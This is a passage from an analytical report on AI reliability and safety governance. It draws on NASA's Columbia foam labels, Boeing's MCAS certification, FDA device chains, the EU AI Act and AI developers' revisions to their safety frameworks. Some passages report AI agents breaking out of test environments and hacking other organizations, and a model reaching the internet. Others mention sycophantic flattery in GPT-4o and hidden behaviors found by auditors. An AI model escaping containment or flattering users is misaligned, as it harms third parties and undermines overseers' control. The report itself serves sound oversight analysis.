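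Other work has reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as features, which researchers train a second model to extract. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributed the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

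In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model, given only a description, could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons have several meanings.

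Skeptics think the excitement is premature. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, is more neutral and says that superposition in language models remains a hypothesis. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is also unclear whether the findings apply to the leading companies' closed models.

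Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. Inspecting neurons may therefore reveal changes that a test of the model's answers would miss, but it requires the model's internal files, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

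### Opacity, change and open-ended use

If these findings hold up, AI will fit Dekker's definition of unruly technology better than it does now, because engineers will understand the parts but still be unsure how those parts behave in use. Someone who knew what every neuron responds to would still have to work out what billions of calculations will produce from a new document.

No study has measured how much of the uncertainty comes from each source, but the uncertainty from changing behavior is the easiest to reduce. A company that keeps using one dated version of a model, and tests a new version before upgrading, avoids most of the surprises that Chen, Kirgis and their colleagues found, though not faults like Anthropic's.

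Opacity matters less when the task is narrow. Testers can estimate how often a model misfiles invoices by running it on a few thousand representative cases, without knowing how it works, provided that the invoices stay much the same.

Open-ended use is the hardest problem, and better access to the model does not solve it. OpenAI had complete access to GPT-4o, made the changes itself and tested the result, but still missed the flattery because it had no test for it. Its tests had not kept up with changes in how people used ChatGPT. One lesson the company drew was that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

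Opacity makes a model's limits harder to know. Engineers have a theory of how steel fails, but there is no comparable theory for extending a model's test results to a new kind of task, so each small addition to a model's work needs its own test.

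## Adoption histories: how early integration choices shape later reliance on AI

Even if a company tests an AI model carefully, choices it made years earlier may limit what it can do with the results. Dekker's standard example of such a choice is NASA's decision to reclassify foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

### What the foam label changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a series of changes in how NASA treated foam damage, where Dekker presents a small early change. The original design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 damaged tiles. In 1990 it began to describe foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning something to repair between flights. In 1992 one office called it an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue. By 1993 NASA classed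 foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience.

These labels mattered because they led to different procedures. When NASA recorded a problem as an In-Flight Anomaly, someone had to resolve it before the next launch or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. On 7 October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the left bipod ramp, which covers a fitting that joins the orbiter to the tank, and hit a booster rocket. NASA had recorded every earlier foam loss it noticed from this ramp as an anomaly. This time managers instead assigned an "action", with an explanation due by 5 December, although the next shuttle was scheduled to launch on 10 November. The deadline was later postponed until after Columbia's planned return.

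Program rules did not require readiness reviews to discuss open actions, so the October strike does not appear in the documents for Columbia's review. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's wing. The contractor at first classed this strike as outside past experience, but a safety official who heard about a possible request for military photographs of the wing was told that the strike was "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA withdrew its request for the photographs within 90 minutes. One mission earlier, many of the managers involved had accepted a written argument that it was safe to fly with foam losses, and they would have had to contradict it to call the new strike dangerous. The head of the mission management team reread the argument during the flight and called it "lousy".

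The board thought managers might have acted differently, or might not have launched Columbia at all, if they had classed the October loss as a more serious threat. The board's own account of earlier losses gives some reason to doubt this. NASA closed the anomaly from a 1983 loss after repairing the orbiter, and recorded no correction of the cause in the closing documents. In 1992 it closed another, two days before the next flight, by calling the damage an accepted risk. A stricter label in 2002 would have forced a discussion, but managers could still have closed the anomaly as NASA had closed the earlier ones and launched Columbia.

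### One supplier for classified work

NASA could at least change its own rules. An organization that rents an AI model also depends on its supplier's decisions.

Engineers described the technical side of this dependence long before companies began paying for chatbots. David Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized the problem in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "changing anything changes everything". A machine-learning model combines all its inputs, so when engineers alter one, the model may give different weight to the others. Sculley and colleagues also warned that some teams, which they called undeclared consumers, build on a model's output without telling its owners, so the owners cannot know what an improvement to the model will break.

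In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available in the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anthropic wanted contract terms that restricted uses associated with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, as Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic sued, but in September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

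People disagreed about how hard it would be to replace Claude at the Pentagon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the contractor Palantir calls it "simple to swap out the models". Military users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* expected it to take much longer, because they would have to rebuild integrations and revalidate systems. Palantir's Maven platform, which analyzes intelligence and supports targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel.

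By September the military had moved about 90 percent of the work off Anthropic, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the military missed an end-of-August target because Claude was embedded in several systems, and that it had stopped using Claude by 5 October. The change took about seven months from the formal notice in March, far less than the 18 months some users had feared. One official told Air Force Times that people complied because "no one wants to end their career over this", and few companies could put such pressure on their staff.

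Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but gave no error rates from before and after the change. The first choice of supplier had lasting consequences, but it is unknown whether it made the military's work less safe.

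### How often companies change models

A company's first choice of AI model matters more when the model is hard to replace. In an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a working application within the past year. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 70 percent of these swaps took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 percent took almost no effort. This means about 6 percent of all respondents worked at a company that had made a nearly effortless swap. In 45 percent of swaps, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

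Executives seem to underestimate the work of changing AI suppliers. *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (商傳媒, 2026) reports a survey of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. In it, 89 percent had expected to be able to change AI suppliers within a month, but only 42 percent of those who tried said it went smoothly. In an IBM survey covered in *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (クラウド Watch, 2026), about 70 percent of executives said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be hard. Both companies sell products in this market. Changing suppliers is also hard outside AI. *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that most businesses say leaving their cloud provider would take weeks or months.

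Switching is easier when people have built less around a model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4 percent of 237 chatbot users had used two or more models in six months. The popular apps examined in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) also used more than one model, and users adopted better models quickly. PayPal has more to redo when it changes models, because it has to repeat any fine-tuning. This is partly why it decided to fine-tune less.

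Companies change providers much less often than they change models. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, cites a survey in which 11 percent of teams had changed providers in a year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

Market shares have nevertheless moved quickly. In the same firm's figures, Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27. But total spending on generative AI grew about 22-fold in that time. If spending on models grew at the same rate, OpenAI's sales rose about twelvefold, so the shares could have shifted without many customers leaving.

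Customers can stay with a supplier for reasons other than switching costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many AI models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the text there, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens (units of text), compared with $0.23 for open models. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs. But changing models is fairly easy on OpenRouter, so customers may simply have thought the closed models were better or safer to rely on. Customers can also switch despite the difficulty if the saving is large enough. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

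### Forced migrations

Suppliers also retire old models, which forces customers to choose again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has had to make such changes roughly every 12 months for every product built on a retired model.

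Verint's earlier choices limited its options for replacing the model. The service needed answers in XML, a structured format, which ruled out two OpenAI models that could not produce it consistently. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate candidate, but it was relatively expensive and available in only one of the four non-US regions compared. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement because it covered all four regions, cost less than the old model and gave more correct answers. The prompt written for Claude worked well on the new models, so this early choice was less binding than one might expect.

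A retirement can even loosen a supplier's hold. Suppose a rival's model would save a company s dollars a month for the T months before the next change, and moving to it would cost C. Moving voluntarily pays only if

sT > C

Moving to a rival's model would save the company $4,000 a month for 12 months, or $48,000, but the move would cost $60,000, so the company should stay. If the supplier retires the old model and moving to its successor would cost $45,000, switching to the rival would cost only $15,000 more than staying with the supplier, and the $48,000 saving would make leaving worthwhile.

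Having several AI suppliers protects a company less than it seems to. According to Costa, 81 percent of surveyed large companies were using or testing at least three families of models in January 2026. But companies often use them for different jobs. The legal AI company Harvey, which originally relied only on OpenAI, added Anthropic and Google models after tests showed that different models were best at different legal tasks. If one model became unavailable, Harvey would still have to find out how well another did the same tasks. The three leading suppliers also receive 88 to 89 percent of corporate spending on language models, so a serious failure at one could send many customers to the same two alternatives at once.

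### Choices that are harder to reverse

The surveys cover models and suppliers, but other early choices may constrain a company more. There is less evidence about these choices, and much of the argument is based on how work is organized.

An AI agent's default permissions are hard to change once a company has organized its work around them, even if the setting itself is simple. If an agent can send refunds without approval from the first day, the company will plan its staffing around instant refunds, and an administrator who later turns approval on will find that nobody has time to approve refunds. A company that starts with approval can relax it without this problem, so the cautious default is easier to reverse.

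Access to records works in a similar way. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, where the military's AI platform could not read the official's inbox or run agents. A gain that large is a good reason to grant access. But once an AI system can search everything, staff have less reason to file documents so that a person can find them. The company can withdraw access later, but that won't organize the files or remove any confidential details that have already spread to other documents.

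A staff role is probably the hardest thing to restore once it has been dropped. The Pentagon's staff could return to Excel because they were still there and knew how to do the work. If a company dismisses its claims reviewers and wants them back three years later, it may have to train new ones with nobody left who remembers how to recognize a bad decision. Keeping a few reviewers on a sample of cases would preserve some of that knowledge.

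How a company defines an error affects what it later learns about its AI system. Most automated measures count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but Verint counts it separately because it would rather the system admit ignorance than make a confident mistake. When its engineers tried an automatic prompt optimizer, one new prompt reduced mistakes but raised the refusal rate on the company's own test from 2.1 to 7.5 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether refusals count as errors. A company can change its definition at any time, but it can recount old errors only if it has kept the original answers.

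Verint also compared each candidate with the old model, so the first model became the standard for its successors. To guard against decline, it dropped candidates that were not clearly more accurate than the old model. A less strict company might accept any replacement that was not measurably worse. If its tests could not detect a loss of three percentage points, accuracy could fall by 15 points over five annual replacements without a failed test. As with gradually lengthened tasks, comparing the latest results with the original ones would reveal the decline.

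### Lock-in and its limits

The evidence points to ordinary lock-in, a form of path dependence, and for suppliers the lock-in is fairly weak. Switching suppliers usually takes weeks or months of work, and people can see why. Sensitive dependence would make similar companies diverge, but large companies that began with different suppliers seem to be converging on the same three. The foam label doesn't fit sensitive dependence either, because managers made the crucial change only three months before the accident and investigators could follow its effects from meeting to meeting.

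A single history cannot show how a different first choice would have turned out. If the Pentagon had started with two suppliers, it might have replaced Claude in weeks, or it might have built separate systems around each and had just as much trouble. The music experiment could answer this kind of question because it ran eight parallel worlds.

A company with 40 similar offices could do something comparable. It would require approval for an agent's actions in 20 randomly chosen offices and allow automatic action in the other 20. After six months, every office could choose its own setting. If the two groups still differed a year later, the initial default would have had a lasting effect; if they had converged, the effect would have been temporary. If offices that began with the same default ended up with very different outcomes, that would be a reason to look for sensitive dependence, though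 existing differences between the offices could also explain them.

Model retirements offer a cheaper way to study supplier choice. Suppliers set the dates, usually without considering any one customer's circumstances. Researchers could compare companies whose model is retired this year with similar companies whose model will stay available for another year. If many more companies in the first group changed suppliers, switching costs had probably been keeping them with their old ones.

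## Regulators and certifiers: how approval can follow practice

A regulator can become tied to its own earlier approvals. Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals with the FAA's acceptance or approval, and each new interval became the starting point for the next. Something similar can happen when a regulator approves a new aircraft, medical device or AI model.

### How MCAS passed certification

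Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how this software came into service. The report was written by the committee's Democratic staff, who heavily blame both Boeing and the FAA. But they had about 600,000 pages of records, and other investigators reached several of the same conclusions.

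The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer can get a modified design approved by amending the old certificate. In 2012 the FAA judged the MAX a significant change, so it had to meet current regulations unless Boeing qualified for an exception. Boeing sought an exception from the requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots sort out several warnings at once and has been common on newly certified airliners since 1982. It argued that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA agreed. This was approval by comparison, in which an old design becomes a reason not to meet a newer standard. Boeing had listed 201 significant changes, and an international panel of aviation authorities later found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address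 their cumulative effects.

The 737 MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions, and the MCAS software was meant to counter this. In June 2013, Boeing employees recorded a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. If they emphasized that it was new, they wrote, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan. Labeling MCAS as part of Speed Trim let a new function benefit from the approval of an old one. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and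 called it new. An international panel found that the FAA had received the information in fragments, which went to separate groups.

Boeing made the largest change in March 2016, after test pilots found that the airplane handled badly near a stall at low speed. It let MCAS act at lower speeds and increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The original version acted only when both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle of the wing to the oncoming air) were above set limits. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had to drop the G-force condition for low speeds, which left a single angle-of-attack sensor as the only guard against a false activation. The airplane carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used one at a time. The version on a military tanker used at least two and could move the stabilizer only once per activation.

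Boeing expanded the scope of MCAS in a redesign but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed, and it left some certification documents describing the earlier, weaker version. Within hours of the redesign's approval, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

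Boeing had evidence that should have prompted a closer look. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not give it to the FAA, because no rule required it to. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. At this step, people treated the required disclosures as if they were all the regulator needed to know.

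Meanwhile, the FAA was handing over more of the assessment to Boeing because it depended on the company's own experts. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32 percent) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent). The FAA had originally kept two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the airplane that March.

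Drift explains the FAA's part in this better than it explains Boeing's. The FAA delegated more over several years, and each transfer may well have looked like a sensible use of limited staff. But MCAS gained most of its power in one large step, and some Boeing employees described it in a way meant to avoid scrutiny. They may have sincerely thought the weak 2013 version was harmless. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had simply judged badly.

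### Medical AI and chains of equivalence

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves most medical devices by comparing them with devices already legally on the market. Under the 510(k) route, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one of these existing devices, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. The new device may use different technology if it is as safe and effective as the predicate and the technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

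IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) had come through 510(k) and 40 through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with no predicate. Only 21 had gone through premarket approval, the strictest route, in which a company must show that its device is safe and effective in its own right.

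Each device in a chain can resemble the one before it even if the last has little in common with the first. Suppose one software product lets a radiologist trace an organ on a scan by hand. A second suggests an outline using fixed rules, a third draws it with a neural network, and a fourth does the same on scans from a different type of machine. All four help a radiologist outline an organ, but the fourth, unlike the first, can itself miss part of the organ, and may do so more often on some patients than others.

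*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) mapped these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third originated from devices that used no AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. The researchers thought this raised safety concerns, though they found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI parts.

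The small number of recalls is only mildly reassuring, because companies recall a device after someone notices a problem, and few studies look for effects on patients. A review of cleared AI devices covered in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* found only three, or 0.2 percent, that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. The newest device may be far better than earlier ones, so its distance from the first is not evidence of lost safety. Researchers could check by running several generations on the same scans and comparing the results with the patients' later diagnoses.

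### Changes approved in advance

A company that retrains a cleared model normally needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) calls these plans the most significant recent mechanism for managing a device after authorization. Companies can use them on all three authorization routes.

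The company writes a plan in three parts, which describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will retrain and test each new version, and assess the benefits and risks. In its guidance, the FDA asks the company to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes as well as the effect of each. If the company follows the plan, it can release new versions without another application.

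The law also includes a safeguard against drift. Only the version the FDA originally cleared can serve as a predicate for another device, so unreviewed changes made later under the plan can't become the starting point for the next approval.

The remaining weakness is that the FDA reviews the test in advance, but the company carries it out. Suppose a plan requires a new version to find at least 90 percent of tumors in a sample of 200 scans that each contain one. A version with a true detection rate of 88 percent would pass by luck more than one time in five. If the company tried five such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass is just over 70 percent. The FDA could reduce this risk by requiring the company to report every version it tested, including those that failed.

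### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most standalone systems, the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change it did not plan for in the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

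Suppose a recruitment company builds its product on a language model rented from a supplier that replaces the model every few months. Each time, the company would first have to judge whether its original assessment had covered such replacements, then whether the new model affected compliance. As with gradually lengthened tasks, it would need to compare the new model with the one it originally assessed, not just with the previous one.

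These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for standalone high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

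Legislators debated the postponement openly and passed it as a single large change, so it is not itself drift, but it could encourage drift. Companies will have 16 more months to develop habits with standalone systems, and the people writing the standards may come to treat those habits as normal. This would illustrate Wynne's point that rules follow practice. The same law tightened some controls. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists new bans, in force from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.

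### Enforcement in late 2026

The Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate suspected violations of these rules and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role.

The Commission may soon use these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. The investigations could open in December or January. So far the Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

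Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer matters for drift because developers may relax their practices long before they release a model. A regulator that can look only at released products would miss this, much as the FAA missed Boeing's simulator result.

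Three US states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

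### Four routes to erosion

A regulator that depends on a firm's expertise can lose effective control over that firm. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* explains that governments like delegated regulation partly because it is much cheaper than employing enough of their own experts. But delegation means that the firm's employees must judge their employer's work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". AI regulators face a harder version of this problem, since developers control access to their unreleased models and know the most about them. Independent auditors can help if they have enough access and skill to run their own tests.

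Even an expert and fully independent regulator can be misled when it judges a system by comparing it with the last version approved. People disagree about how much reviewing the total change would have helped with the MAX. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reported that the experts it interviewed did not think an entirely new certification would have produced a safer airplane. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". The committee did agree that reviewers should consider the combined effect of multiple changes over time.

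Regulators may also mistake compliance records for evidence of safety. After the first MAX crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its draft report found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". More thorough record-keeping would not have fixed this, because the rules did not require the most important information. The new state audits could have the same weakness. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its published framework, the developer can pass every year while gradually loosening the framework.

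Shared norms are the hardest route to detect. Regulators and firms that have worked together for years may come to agree on what counts as an acceptable risk. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Shared norms could explain these decisions, but so could political pressure or honest technical disagreement. One way to check is to ask a regulator with a different history. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

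These routes need different remedies. If the FAA had hired hundreds more engineers but told them to examine only what had changed since the last 737, they might still have missed how the changes worked together. A review of the whole airplane would have been little use if the reviewers had relied on Boeing's outdated description of MCAS.

### When regulators pushed back

Regulators have also stopped unsafe practices and tightened standards that had slipped. After the Alaska Airlines crash, the FAA cut the greasing interval to about a quarter of its previous length. In January 2013, the FAA and other regulators grounded Boeing's new 787 worldwide after two battery incidents, before anyone had died. The NTSB later found that the FAA's oversight of the battery's certification had been inadequate.

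The FDA has also effectively broken a chain of equivalence, but only after many women had been injured. In 1996 it cleared ProteGen, a surgical mesh for treating incontinence in women. The manufacturer recalled it in 1999 over safety problems, but other meshes that had relied on it as a predicate stayed on the market. As injuries from mesh accumulated, the FDA in 2016 moved mesh inserted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse into its strictest category, which required manufacturers to show that each product was safe and effective in its own right. In 2019 the FDA judged that the remaining manufacturers had not done so and ordered them to stop selling these products.

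The effect of grounding the MAX is easier to estimate. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed three months later. The grounding probably prevented far fewer than 15 crashes, because Boeing would presumably have finished its fix anyway, but it removed the risk in the meantime. It also gave investigators time to find other safety problems, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

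Boeing and the FAA could also have acted earlier. Under existing FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. If they had correctly classified an MCAS malfunction as potentially catastrophic, this ordinary rule would have required a different design. This is evidence against Dekker's claim that complex systems cannot be regulated. But regulation can also have side effects. Boeing made MCAS more powerful partly to meet the FAA's requirements for how an airplane behaves near a stall.

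It is much harder to say what would have happened with no regulator at all. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating most certification work, so extensive delegation can coexist with an excellent safety record, at least for a time. Airlines might have flown almost as safely without the FAA, because crashes are very expensive for them, or the certification system might have kept many bad designs out of service.

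A regulator could learn more by randomly selecting some delegated approvals and having its own experts repeat the work. If they found serious mistakes in 2 of 100 approvals, the regulator could roughly estimate how many it was missing elsewhere. The FDA or the AI Office could do the same with model updates that companies had classified as minor.

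## Safety policies and staff testimony at AI developers: drift or learning

Much of the protection around advanced AI consists of rules that developers wrote for themselves. The most important are safety frameworks, in which a company names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards each one requires. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and lawmakers increasingly build reporting duties around them. A company that revises its framework may therefore also change its legal obligations.

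### Four mechanisms from past disasters

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the organizations building AI are prone to drift, however capable their models become. They take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and illustrate them with Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

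Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto people who want to slow down, as happened to Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. Relying on a clean record creates false assurance, so each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard for the next one.

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. At Three Mile Island, operators dealt with small faults informally and did not report them systematically. At an AI company, a safety researcher's concern may never reach the managers who decide on a release. Independent oversight also erodes, as it did at the FAA. In AI, this happens because expertise in the newest models is mainly at the companies that build them, and because developers define and run their own evaluations.

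The mapping is plausible but rests mostly on analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases can't show how often such conditions end in failure. They also write that "consistency is not proof", since researchers resign and policies change in organizations that are learning too. Normalization also means moving away from a standard, which is harder to identify at AI developers. Investigators could compare NASA's practice with the original O-ring design, but AI developers are setting their standards as they go, so an observer often can't say what they have departed from.

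Safety frameworks are a partial exception because the companies publish dated versions. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the revisions with outside events. Revisions should come after new safety information if a company is learning, but after rivals' moves, and with more permissive wording, if it is normalizing deviance.

### The revisions in order

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The main public changes since April 2025, including changes in practice that neither company wrote into its framework, are these:

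| Date | Company | Change | Main reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | Rivals | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause alone; adds regular risk reports | Rivals, weak regulation, experience | Mostly looser |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes a second framework for legal compliance | New laws | Little change |
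| July 2026 | OpenAI | Suspends internal use of a long-running model, then adds tests and monitoring | Failures seen in use | Tighter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some training for two weeks; widens monitoring | July incident, test results | Tighter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | A model reached the internet | Tighter |
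| September 2026 | OpenAI | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety standards not met | Tighter |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Gives outside evaluators employee-like access | Public accountability | Tighter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Lets in four outside assessors; describes safety reviews at three stages | Public accountability, July incident | Tighter |

The reasons given for both changes that loosened a commitment concerned competitors. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the clause on competitors. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it would not use the clause lightly and would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

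When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost quotes a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

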